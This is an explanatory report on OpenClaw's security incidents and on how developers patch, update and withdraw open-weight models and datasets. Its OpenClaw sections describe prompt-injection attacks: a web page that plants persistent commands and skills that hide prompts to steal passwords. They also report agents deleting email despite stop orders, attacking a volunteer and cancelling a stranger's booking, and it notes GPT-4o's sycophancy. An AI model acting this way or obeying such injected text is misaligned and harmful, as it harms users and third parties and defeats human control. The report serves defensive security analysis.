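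OpenClaw did things that commercial assistants did not yet do well. A user could message it from a phone and have it work on a computer at home, or tell it to run a task every morning. Willison considered these its main attractions. He noted in February that Anthropic's Claude Code had only just become controllable from a phone and still had no documented way to schedule tasks. OpenClaw users could also choose among models from different companies and keep the assistant's files on their own machine. Some users had never programmed before. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, said that OpenClaw managed other agents for him while he played with his three small children.

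According to VentureBeat, researchers at IBM concluded from OpenClaw that a capable agent does not have to come from a large company that controls every part of it. They also said OpenClaw is so powerful because it can have full access to the user's system. That access also makes a mistake or a break-in more damaging.

### One click to take over a computer

The most serious early flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, was in the control page, which a user opens in a browser to manage OpenClaw. The page stored a secret token that proved the user's identity to the gateway, the part of the program that receives commands.

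A link to the control page could include the address of a gateway. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that address without checking it and sent the token there. An attacker could put the address of their own server in a link, persuade someone to click it and collect the token. With the token, the attacker could send commands to the victim's real gateway, turn off confirmation requests and run programs on the victim's computer. The whole attack took milliseconds, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems.

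GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers could exploit it even on copies that accepted connections only from the computer they ran on, because the victim's browser made the first connection from that same computer.

Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits two outside researchers, André Baptista and Mav Levin, with discovering the flaw. Steinberger released a repaired version on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), and the official record of the flaw followed on 1 February. Users who updated at once were therefore protected before most attackers could read about the flaw, but the others still had a vulnerable program when a description of how to attack it became public.

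Another weakness, prompt injection, has no simple fix. Agents read web pages and emails, and a model can mistake text in them for instructions from its user. On 3 February, MITRE recorded a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a malicious web page made OpenClaw run a script. The script added instructions to the text that OpenClaw gave the model in later sessions, so the attacker could keep sending commands. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from websites, users and add-ons in the same memory, with no record of which to trust. Steinberger fairly called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry, but the damage it can do depends on what a program lets the model access.

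### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can install add-ons called skills, which give the agent instructions and code for new tasks. Many come from ClawHub (originally ClawdHub), a marketplace where anyone could share one. A skill runs with all the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can contain instructions to hand over the user's passwords, with no need to break into the computer.

Researchers demonstrated this on 26 January with a skill that contained a hidden malicious prompt. They exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and the marketplace recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. This suggests that the ranking was easy to manipulate, but it is weaker evidence that 4,000 people ran the skill.

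The networking and security company Cisco examined a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and found nine security problems, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to a server its author controlled. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that someone had pushed the skill to the top of the marketplace. This case doesn't show what share of all skills were malicious. The security firm Snyk found a risk of prompt injection in 36% of them, but that figure doesn't measure malice either, because an honest author can create such a risk through carelessness.

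### Why the counts of exposed copies differ

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many people rented cheap cloud servers and opened the control page to the internet so they could reach it from elsewhere. Within a few weeks, security companies had scanned for these copies and published totals ranging from about 1,800 to 135,000.

VentureBeat gave the lowest figure and did not say how it was obtained. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how the security company Bitsight scanned daily for the port (numbered channel) that OpenClaw normally uses. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 copies in the first 24 hours of scanning, and the company then published a running total,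 updated every 15 minutes. The press report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* took its figure from SecurityScorecard later in February. The last row of the table comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Source | Count | Date | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Over 1,800 | Not stated | Exposed copies leaking keys, chats or account details |
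| Censys | 21,639 | 31 January | Copies whose page title used either of two older names |
| Cruz | Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | All the different copies seen in daily scans, added together |
| SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000, later over 135,000 | February | Copies found by continuous scanning |
| CyberDesserts | 63,070 | 31 March | Copies that Censys identified as OpenClaw on four ports |

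The first two figures are compatible, because a copy can be visible without leaking anything. Much of the remaining difference comes from when the scans were done. Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, so two careful scans a few days apart would have produced very different counts.

Counting all the copies found over several daily scans also produces a larger total than any single day's scan. If 20,000 copies are online each day and 1,000 of them are replaced by new ones every day, 13 daily scans will find 32,000 copies (20,000 + 12 × 1,000), although there are never more than 20,000 online at once. People were constantly starting and abandoning copies of OpenClaw, so Bitsight's count of 30,000 does not necessarily mean that more copies were online at once than Censys's 21,639.

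Companies also counted different units. An early SecurityScorecard scan found 40,214 copies at 28,663 internet addresses, or about 1.4 copies per address, according to Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*. Two reports on the same scan would seem to contradict each other if one quoted the number of copies and the other the number of addresses.

CyberDesserts infers that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, but this compares totals from two different companies, even if their techniques were similar. It also conflicts with a count of almost 500,000 that Etay Maor of Cato Networks obtained from Censys's data at a security conference in March, according to Claw Times. CyberDesserts published its exact search and the times of the scans, which makes its count of 63,070 easier to check. The difference between any two of these totals is not a reliable measure of how quickly users were securing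 their machines.

### What exposure shows about harm

Most of the copies that Censys found still required visitors to enter a token. This gave some protection, but Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly checked some exposed copies by hand and found eight with no login. Two of these revealed months of private conversations. VentureBeat does not report how many copies he checked, so the proportion without a login is unknown.

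Attackers were looking for exposed copies of OpenClaw. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on the program's usual port and received the first probes within minutes. Some tried commands that matched the program's code so closely that the attackers must have read it. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies to earlier breaches, but an earlier breach at the same address does not prove that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

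The scans also missed some users at risk, because a copy that outsiders couldn't see was still open to the one-click attack until its owner updated it. OpenClaw could also cause harm without an attacker. In February a user named Summer Yue told it to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation to fit the model's limits, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to her computer to shut it down.

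The same month, an agent apparently running on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code for a charting library. Willison thought the agent could have done this by itself but noted that its owner could also have told it to. In August, an OpenClaw agent trying to move up the waiting list for a gym class used a flaw in the booking site to cancel a stranger's reservation. Counts of exposed machines would not have predicted these cases.

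### What Steinberger could and could not change

Steinberger controlled the next version, the official instructions and the marketplace. The first release under the name OpenClaw contained 34 security-related changes and removed the option to run the gateway without a login. He later published a document explaining which behaviours were flaws and which were intended. He also had VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, scan skills on ClawHub.

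He could not make anyone install the new release, and OpenClaw had no central way to stop or update installed copies. Bitsight expected both older versions to decline after the final change of name, but the number of Moltbot copies kept rising. Cruz did not find out why people were still installing them. The fix for the one-click flaw came out on the same day as the new name, so copies still named Moltbot probably lacked it.

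Users could also bypass the safeguards. The installation screen warned them of the dangers, but many clicked past it. When someone opened OpenClaw to the internet, the control page displayed an error and recommended a private network connection instead. Many people looked for an easier way. Some changed a setting that the instructions said to use only on a trusted network. Others put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside requests, in front of OpenClaw. The forwarded requests appeared to come from the computer running OpenClaw, so it let them in without a login. Steinberger fixed the version of this problem that O'Reilly had found, but he could not inspect every user's network for others.

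He also could not control copies of the code. Impostors posted altered versions, which was dangerous, but other developers were also free to build safer ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw and praised NanoClaw, a much smaller program with about 4,000 lines of code at its core. By default, NanoClaw runs everything inside containers, which are sealed-off areas of the computer.

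### Help from outsiders, and its cost

Because the code was public, researchers could find flaws without OpenClaw's permission and show exactly where the flaws were. Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security reports, according to OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Many described intended behaviour, such as the agent running commands.

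Steinberger blamed much of this on researchers and AI tools producing alarming reports for credit. He had reason to complain, but even without the invalid reports, the 535 published ones averaged nearly five a day, which was still more than a hobby developer could have handled. The total is also ambiguous evidence about safety, since a heavily examined program will have more published flaws than an equally flawed one that nobody has examined.

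He objected more strongly to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. The researchers had turned off the safeguards and given the agents broad access. He was right that the results do not describe a default installation, but they may describe some real ones, since many users also changed the defaults.

### What providers, employers and governments did

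OpenClaw could still use Claude after Anthropic restricted flat-rate subscriptions in April. OpenAI supported the project with computing power and a tool for finding security flaws. In February it hired Steinberger, who wrote on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain independent.

Employers first had to find out whether their staff were using OpenClaw. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes looking for machines that contact OpenClaw's website. This works on computers the employer manages, but not on a cloud server that an employee rents privately and connects to a work account. VentureBeat advised employers to set rules before trying a ban, because staff would otherwise hide their experiments. Limiting what a work account can reach also helps, even when the employer never finds the agent.

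Belgium's cybersecurity centre issued an emergency warning on 2 February and a Chinese ministry followed on 5 February, according to OpenClaw Hub's *CVE-2026-25253 Explained*. Two weeks later, Microsoft published advice on isolating the program. On 11 March, Chinese authorities barred state enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, and told bank employees to declare existing copies. Around the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it.

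The Chinese restrictions may well have worked inside the offices they covered, but scans of the public internet can't show this. At the end of March, about half of the 63,070 visible copies were on servers run by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Most of those copies probably belonged to private developers and companies, which the restrictions did not cover.

### From one developer to a foundation

In July 2026 the project announced that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looked after it and had hired full-time staff. The announcement names the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. Tencent had assigned full-time maintainers to security, and NVIDIA and Microsoft had built products on the code. Steinberger still made the main technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI. The foundation calls itself neutral, and its licence lets anyone copy the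 code and develop it separately, but a decision that favoured one model provider over another would cast doubt on that neutrality.

The foundation also claimed that people were creating 4.5 million new "claws" a week. It did not explain how it counted them or how many remained in use, so the figure does not measure the number of users.

Success made the program harder to maintain. After two faulty releases in April, the project published an explanation titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week". It had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, before it stopped for nearly seven weeks to rework the program and its release process. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, reports that 933 people contributed to the version released on 30 August, 569 of them for the first time. That version contained about half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted. By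 the time another release followed in October, Red Hat, which supports open-source software for businesses, had become a sponsor.

### A procedure for the first days of sudden growth

Steinberger had no reason in November to expect this much attention. A developer who publishes an agent today has reason to expect it and could prepare the following steps in advance.

1. Make the safe way to use the program also the easy way. OpenClaw already accepted only local connections by default, and tens of thousands of people still exposed it, because they wanted to reach it from a phone and the safe method took more work. A built-in private connection would have met that need. The program could also have rejected one-letter tokens. For deletions and other drastic actions, the requirement for approval should be in the program's code, where it can't disappear when the conversation is condensed. That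 might have saved Yue's inbox. Stricter defaults have a cost: when OpenClaw's maintainers tightened the agent's access to files, users complained.

2. Publish a security contact and a short description of what counts as a flaw. The contact made it possible for outsiders to report problems privately, and OpenClaw repaired the one-click flaw before the official record appeared. The description came later, and without it maintainers had to argue over each report of intended behaviour. Asking for a working demonstration would also have made weak reports quicker to reject, though a vague report can still contain a real flaw.

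3. Set up a channel for advisories inside the program, as well as on a website. It should say which versions are dangerous, how to update and what else to do. In this case, users also needed to replace their tokens, since updating would not cancel one that an attacker had already copied. The developer should release an urgent repair by itself. OpenClaw's first release under its final name combined security changes with new chat services and support for more models, which gave cautious users more reasons to wait.

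4. Avoid changing the program's name during the rush, and if it is unavoidable, secure the new accounts before giving up the old ones. Steinberger had a trademark complaint to answer, so he could not simply keep Clawdbot. But during the change to Moltbot, strangers seized his old GitHub and X account names within seconds. He soon recovered them. Impostors also registered similar web addresses and copied the code under a misspelt name. A single official page listing every former name would have helped users who were following old instructions.

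5. Check add-ons before promoting them. A marketplace can accept a new skill without putting it at the top of a list, and it should not use download counts as evidence of safety. Automatic scanning helps but needs people behind it. In one month, ClawHub's moderators closed more than 700 cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. If nobody is available to review skills, the developer can close the marketplace to new ones for a few days, which would be inconvenient but would have stopped both of the malicious skills described above from spreading further.

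6. Recruit maintainers early, but give them power gradually. Steinberger began adding people within days of the surge, and no other step would have worked for long without them. The project then found that some contributors were copying other people's code submissions to build up a record of accepted work, which maintainers had been using as a sign of trust. A new maintainer can sort reports and reproduce flaws before having permission to publish a release. OpenClaw later had two people handle releases, with scripted checks and a sign-off for each one. Until a second person is ready, the developer can reduce the work by postponing new features.

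## Getting a fix to people who already have a copy

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair, which didn't require users to do anything. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

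The developer of an open-weight model can quickly put an earlier or corrected version on its download page, but each person with a copy then has to hear about it, decide to use it and install it.

### From a report to a repair

If a hospital reports that a downloaded model gives wrong drug doses, the developer first has to confirm the fault without a record of the conversation. The hospital may be running a compressed or fine-tuned copy, so the original release may not have the fault. To find out, the developer needs the exact files, settings and prompt, but the hospital may be unable to share the prompt if it contains a patient's details.

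The developer then publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the faulty versions and explains what to do. An advisory on the download page reaches only people who return to it, and someone who copied the files to an offline machine a year ago has no reason to return.

Preparing a fix is also harder for a model than for most software. A programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines, but correcting a model's behaviour usually takes more training, which may alter other behaviour that users rely on. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) notes that full releases are infrequent and costly, so people keep using models with known faults. It proposes a small add-on that steers an existing model's answers towards those of a safer one. Hospital staff could carry the add-on to an offline machine on a memory stick, but they would first have to know it existed.

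Notifying the companies that host the model probably achieves the most for the least effort. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines AI Ping, a service that routes requests to hosted models. Of the 29 providers AI Ping listed in late 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1. A developer could write to 23 companies in an afternoon, and each could move all its customers to a repaired version. The makers of derivatives are harder to find, because so many models on Hugging Face are listed without the model they were built from.

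The developer needs to know how many people have replaced their copies. Download counts for the new version don't show this, since some downloads come from new users and others from people who keep both versions.

### What to prepare before release

An advisory about "versions before 1.2" doesn't help people who can't tell which version they have. Many software developers label versions with three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first changes when an update may break other programs, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs. Hugging Face has no official system like this. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models there and found 148 naming practices. Version names and documentation did not reflect about 41% of the changes to weight files. Some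 developers distinguished major versions from minor ones, but the types of change in each did not differ significantly.

Users also need a way to check that a new version is genuine. A developer can compute a short fingerprint of each file and sign the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed those files and that nobody has altered them since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any size. NVIDIA now signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

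A signature covers only the exact files that the developer signed, and it doesn't show that the model is safe. Compressing a model produces new files that the signature doesn't cover, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the "verifiability gap". A signature from Zhipu on GLM-5.2 would not apply to any of the 141 quantized versions that other people made. Those people would each have to sign their own.

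Weights can't check for updates, so the program that runs them has to do it. It could regularly download a signed list of faulty versions and compare it with the models on the machine. Because the comparison happens locally, the developer would not learn which models the user has. An administrator could carry the same list to machines without an internet connection.

The developer should also have a contact list ready that includes at least the main hosting companies and the makers of popular derivatives. A gated download collects an address from everyone who applies, but not from people who get a copy from someone else. Compulsory registration would also put off people who want the weights for privacy reasons, so an optional mailing list for safety notices may be better.

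### Should updates install themselves?

Automatic updates would help people who never read advisories. But a hospital that has tested one version on its own notes has good reason not to let another replace it automatically. An update can also introduce a fault. In the GPT-4o case, a faulty update reached every user within two days. OpenAI released it after automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off.

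An attacker who stole a developer's signing key could use automatic updates to reach every connected installation at once. Some model files can run code on the user's computer as they load, so the damage could go beyond bad answers. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how programmers use 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for this kind of danger. They found no sign of checks on where a model came from among the recurring patterns in the programmers' code. Some programmers had switched on an option that lets code from the model's page run on their machines. The study did not look at hijacked updates, but it suggests that many projects would not notice one.

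Some users get updates automatically without having chosen to. A program that loads a model from Hugging Face by name, without specifying a version, normally fetches the newest files. If the developer has changed the weights without documenting it, the program's behaviour may change for no apparent reason.

A sensible default is to check for updates automatically but ask the user before installing one, and to keep the old version so that the user can go back. For people who choose automatic installation, the developer can send each update to 1% of them first. With 100,000 such installations, a malicious update discovered at that stage would reach 1,000. A staged rollout protects only against problems that someone is looking for, as OpenAI's small trial shows.

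### How many copies stay unrepaired

Suppose that 100,000 installations have a fault when the developer publishes a repair. The owners of 20% never update. The rest update with a half-life of 14 days, so half of those remaining do so in each two-week period. After t days, the number still unrepaired is

20,000 + 80,000 × (1/2)^(t/14)

Eight weeks is four half-lives, so 80,000/16, or 5,000, of the people who will eventually update have not yet done so. Adding the 20,000 who never will gives 25,000 people without the fix. The total keeps falling after that, but never below 20,000.

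The table shows what happens if the developer halves the time people take to update, or halves the number who never do.

| Time since the repair | Original assumptions | Half-life of 7 days | 10% never update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 60,000 | 40,000 | 55,000 |
| 4 weeks | 40,000 | 25,000 | 32,500 |
| 8 weeks | 25,000 | about 20,300 | about 15,600 |
| 1 year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Faster updating helps most in the first month, when attackers may be rushing to exploit a newly published flaw. For a flaw that causes harm slowly, the people who never update matter more. Over a year, the installations that get the fix run the faulty version for a combined 1.6 million days, compared with 7.3 million for those that never get it.

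### How the model compares with real updates

Older research suggests a 14-day half-life is optimistic. Under the original assumptions, half of all installations have the fix after 20 days. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a study in which the median time to fix half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days, even with automated updating. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a curve of the same shape, but without a group that never updates, and puts the typical time at about 100 days.

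More recent figures are closer to the model's. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes over a billion records from the security company Qualys, which track flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the US government listed the flaw, and about 9% had little prospect of repair. The model's figures are 40% and 20%. But these were urgent flaws in organisations with systems for tracking them, so a hobbyist's copy of an AI model would probably wait longer for a fix. CyberScoop reports from the same Verizon study that these organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

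The case of Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs, suggests that some people keep using faulty versions for years after a fix is released. In late 2021 researchers found Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j with the maximum severity score of 10, and safe versions soon followed. Vulnerable versions still made up 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to figures from the security company Sonatype in SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that the share was still about 13% in 2025, or 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads.

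Sonatype counted downloads, though some press reports describe the figures as installations. A server that nobody has touched since 2021 adds nothing to the total, so the figures can't confirm the model's 20%. They do show that people keep downloading a faulty version long after a fix is available. SC Media's *Widespread Log4Shell compromise lingers, report finds* gives two of the reasons: developers choose a version once and forget about it, or don't realise that another component they use includes Log4j.

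The closest evidence for AI comes from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and recorded the version number of each exposed copy. For each of five flaws, they listed the addresses with a vulnerable version and checked them again on the last day. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had updated, 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still vulnerable.

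Internet addresses change, so some of the copies that disappeared may have been updated and moved. But no more than about 8% of the addresses still visible at the end had an updated copy. That share may be low partly because people who leave a server exposed are unusually careless. For three of the flaws, the repair was also months old when the scans began, so the most diligent users had probably already installed it. The two newer flaws, which the researchers followed from the day of the repair, showed the same pattern.

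For one of those newer flaws, the vulnerable share of exposed copies still fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old installations went offline while new ones arrived with newer versions. A developer that saw only the falling share could easily think its advisory was working.

The model also leaves out people who install the faulty version after the repair comes out. For each flaw, Xu and colleagues found between 882 and 1,796 new addresses running a vulnerable version. The share vulnerable to one flaw, repaired in 2024, rose from 7.9% to 9.3% over the year. The number of faulty copies can therefore grow again, so a developer should check that its own installation guides don't point to an old version.

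### Why people keep the old version

Companies that host models set a date on which an old one stops working, and customers have to switch to another model by then. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days for publicly released ones. Downloaded weights have no such date, so people who have a copy can keep using it even after the developer takes that version off the download page.

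Programmers change the models in their software less often than they change its libraries. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. From one release to the next, the projects changed their models 14.4% of the time and their software libraries 38.1% of the time. Of the model changes, 88.6% added a model and 3.1% replaced one with another. When a better model appears, a project is therefore more likely to run it alongside the old one than to switch.

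Customers can also be slow to leave old versions of hosted open-weight models, even though switching may only require changing the model's name in a request. In Li and colleagues' sample, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still received the most requests in late 2025, after V3.1 and V3.2 had come out. The researchers suggest that customers have already tested the old version, adjusted their prompts to it and worked out its costs. This explanation is plausible, but their data cover only three months of one service's traffic and can't confirm it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) argues that individual users may also build up habits around a model that don't transfer to its replacement.

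These are often good reasons to refuse a new model, but not to refuse a repair. A developer can offer the repair without the new model by issuing a corrected copy of the old version with as few other changes as possible. Ollama's developers don't do this for their program, so a user who wants a security repair has to accept the other changes too.

### Faults that pass to derivatives

A derivative is a separate set of files, so fixing the original doesn't change it. Programmers who copy code into their own projects have the same problem. *COMPASS* (2026) notes that fixes to the original code don't reach the copies by default, and that each project has to adopt them by hand.

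Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 derivatives of 136 flagged models, and the database had also flagged 43 of the derivatives. The number with inherited faults may be higher. In the family they examined most closely, 24 models descended from a text classifier whose file format can run hidden code. Only four had moved to a safer format, and the scanner had not checked most of the 24. Converting a file requires no training, so a repair that requires training would probably spread even less.

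Faults in a model's behaviour can survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. To remove a fault, the maker of a derivative may have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired original model. That requires the original fine-tuning data, some computing power and a continuing interest in the model, and someone who uploaded a derivative as an experiment two years ago may have none of these.

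*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a fix that doesn't depend on a model's maker. One small patch works on many derivatives of the same base model without further training, and whoever runs a derivative can attach or remove it. The researchers studied models with one to two billion weights and chose derivatives with public documentation, so the results may not carry over to much larger models or to derivatives of unknown origin. If a hospital's fine-tuned model no longer has an active maker, the patch might be the only repair available, but the hospital would need to know which base model its own came from.

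## Withdrawing a release

If a developer can't repair a fault quickly, it can still withdraw the faulty version by no longer offering it. A withdrawal ends only the official supply, while a recall also gets existing copies returned, disabled or replaced. Switching off a hosted model does both. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it, but can only ask people to give up the copies they already have.

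### LLaMA: removing links to a leaked model

In early March 2023, a user of the message board 4chan leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the user had shared them as a torrent. People who use torrents send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. If a website removes its link to a torrent, the people sharing the file can keep sharing it. Several torrents of LLaMA were soon available, according to CyberScoop.

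Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and asked websites to remove unauthorised copies. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, named a single project, llama-dl. Other GitHub users had copied the project, and Meta's representative had looked at some of the copies and believed that all or most of them also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

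Hosting sites have a strong reason to cooperate with such requests. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that a single claim of copyright infringement can cost up to $150,000 in damages, and that US law protects a site from liability for its users' uploads if it follows the notice procedure. Sites may therefore remove too much. GitHub, for example, could act on 403 projects without anyone having to check them all.

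The notice made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrents. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask what it had done to track the model's spread and limit the damage. They argued that models like LLaMA, once public, would always be available to people who wanted to misuse them (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

### WizardLM-2: a few hours online

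Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model its researchers published on 15 April 2024, deleting it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority quoted the team's explanation that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces insults, threats and other offensive text. An employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) said Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication.

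By the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because it hadn't been safety tested, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One re-upload, *WizardLM-2-8x22B* on Hugging Face, has shown 9,808 downloads in a month. Its page repeats Microsoft's launch announcement and doesn't mention the missed test.

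The withdrawal also brought a surge of interest, which the hosting company OctoAI noticed, from people who assumed the model must be toxic. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and had another company, Vijil, test it with 9,900 prompts. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the model scored 98 out of 100 for avoiding toxic output, compared with 89 for Mixtral-8x22B, the freely available model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make WizardLM-2.

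Both companies had services to sell, and a toxicity test cannot replace a full safety review. But if the scores are roughly right, WizardLM-2 was less toxic than a model people could already download, so withdrawing it did little to protect them. Microsoft could not have known this without running the test, and it was reasonable to withdraw the model before testing it.

Microsoft was also in a weaker position than Meta to demand that other sites remove their copies. Meta had licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial research, whereas the re-upload of WizardLM-2 lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone pass copies on. A developer that wants grounds to object to re-uploads has to release the model under a licence that restricts redistribution.

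### LAION-5B: helping people clean their copies

The non-profit organisation LAION made LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) investigated whether any of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Fortune (2023) reported that the investigation found more than 3,200 suspected images. Thiel confirmed 1,008 links that still worked and led to known or likely abuse material.

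LAION (2024) says it learned of the findings from the news agency Bloomberg one day before the report came out. It withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and complained that Thiel's group at Stanford University had told the press before telling LAION. Security researchers normally warn the people responsible first, and earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner. But in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said his team started work in September because an outside party had noticed the problem and could not get anyone to act on it.

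LAION then tried to do something about the copies people already had. It urged everyone with the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links. It could not simply publish a list of those links, because the list would have been a guide to finding abuse images. It solved this problem in three steps:

1. Two child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from known abuse images and their web addresses. Thiel supplied more.
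2. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had already computed for its own dataset. This produced 2,236 matches without anyone having to open a link.
3. It removed the matches, along with about 65 million other links that its filters considered suspicious.

Someone with the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete every link the new one lacks. Only about one in 29,000 of those links was matched to abuse images, so the comparison does not reveal which ones those are.

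The cleaned dataset came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. People now have to give their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse material, but the figure covers only material that the child-protection organisations knew about by July 2024.

Unlike downloaded model weights, copies of LAION-5B can be partly disabled, because the dataset links to images instead of containing them. When a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy, including copies whose owners never heard the warning. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead. Deleting an image this way doesn't affect versions that people had already downloaded, but it comes closer to a recall than anything Meta or Microsoft could do.

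Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Stable Diffusion: from research release to abuse

The best known of these models is Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Stability AI released it with the AI company Runway and researchers at the university LMU Munich. When Stability AI published its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers, according to ActuIA. It released them to everyone 12 days later.

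The beta testers had used the model through Discord, a chat service. The public version needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it on an ordinary gaming computer and make images offline, where neither Stability AI nor Discord could see them. Stability AI could learn a lot about image quality from a beta test on a shared service, but much less about what people would make in private.

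Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically, and a filter that removed unwanted images by default. Users could adjust the filter, and soon learned to switch it off.

Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page as disputed but left the model available. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, and Stability AI dropped the request. In 2024, when journalists asked about abuse, Stability AI stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Organisations that develop a model together should agree before release which of them will be responsible for withdrawing it.

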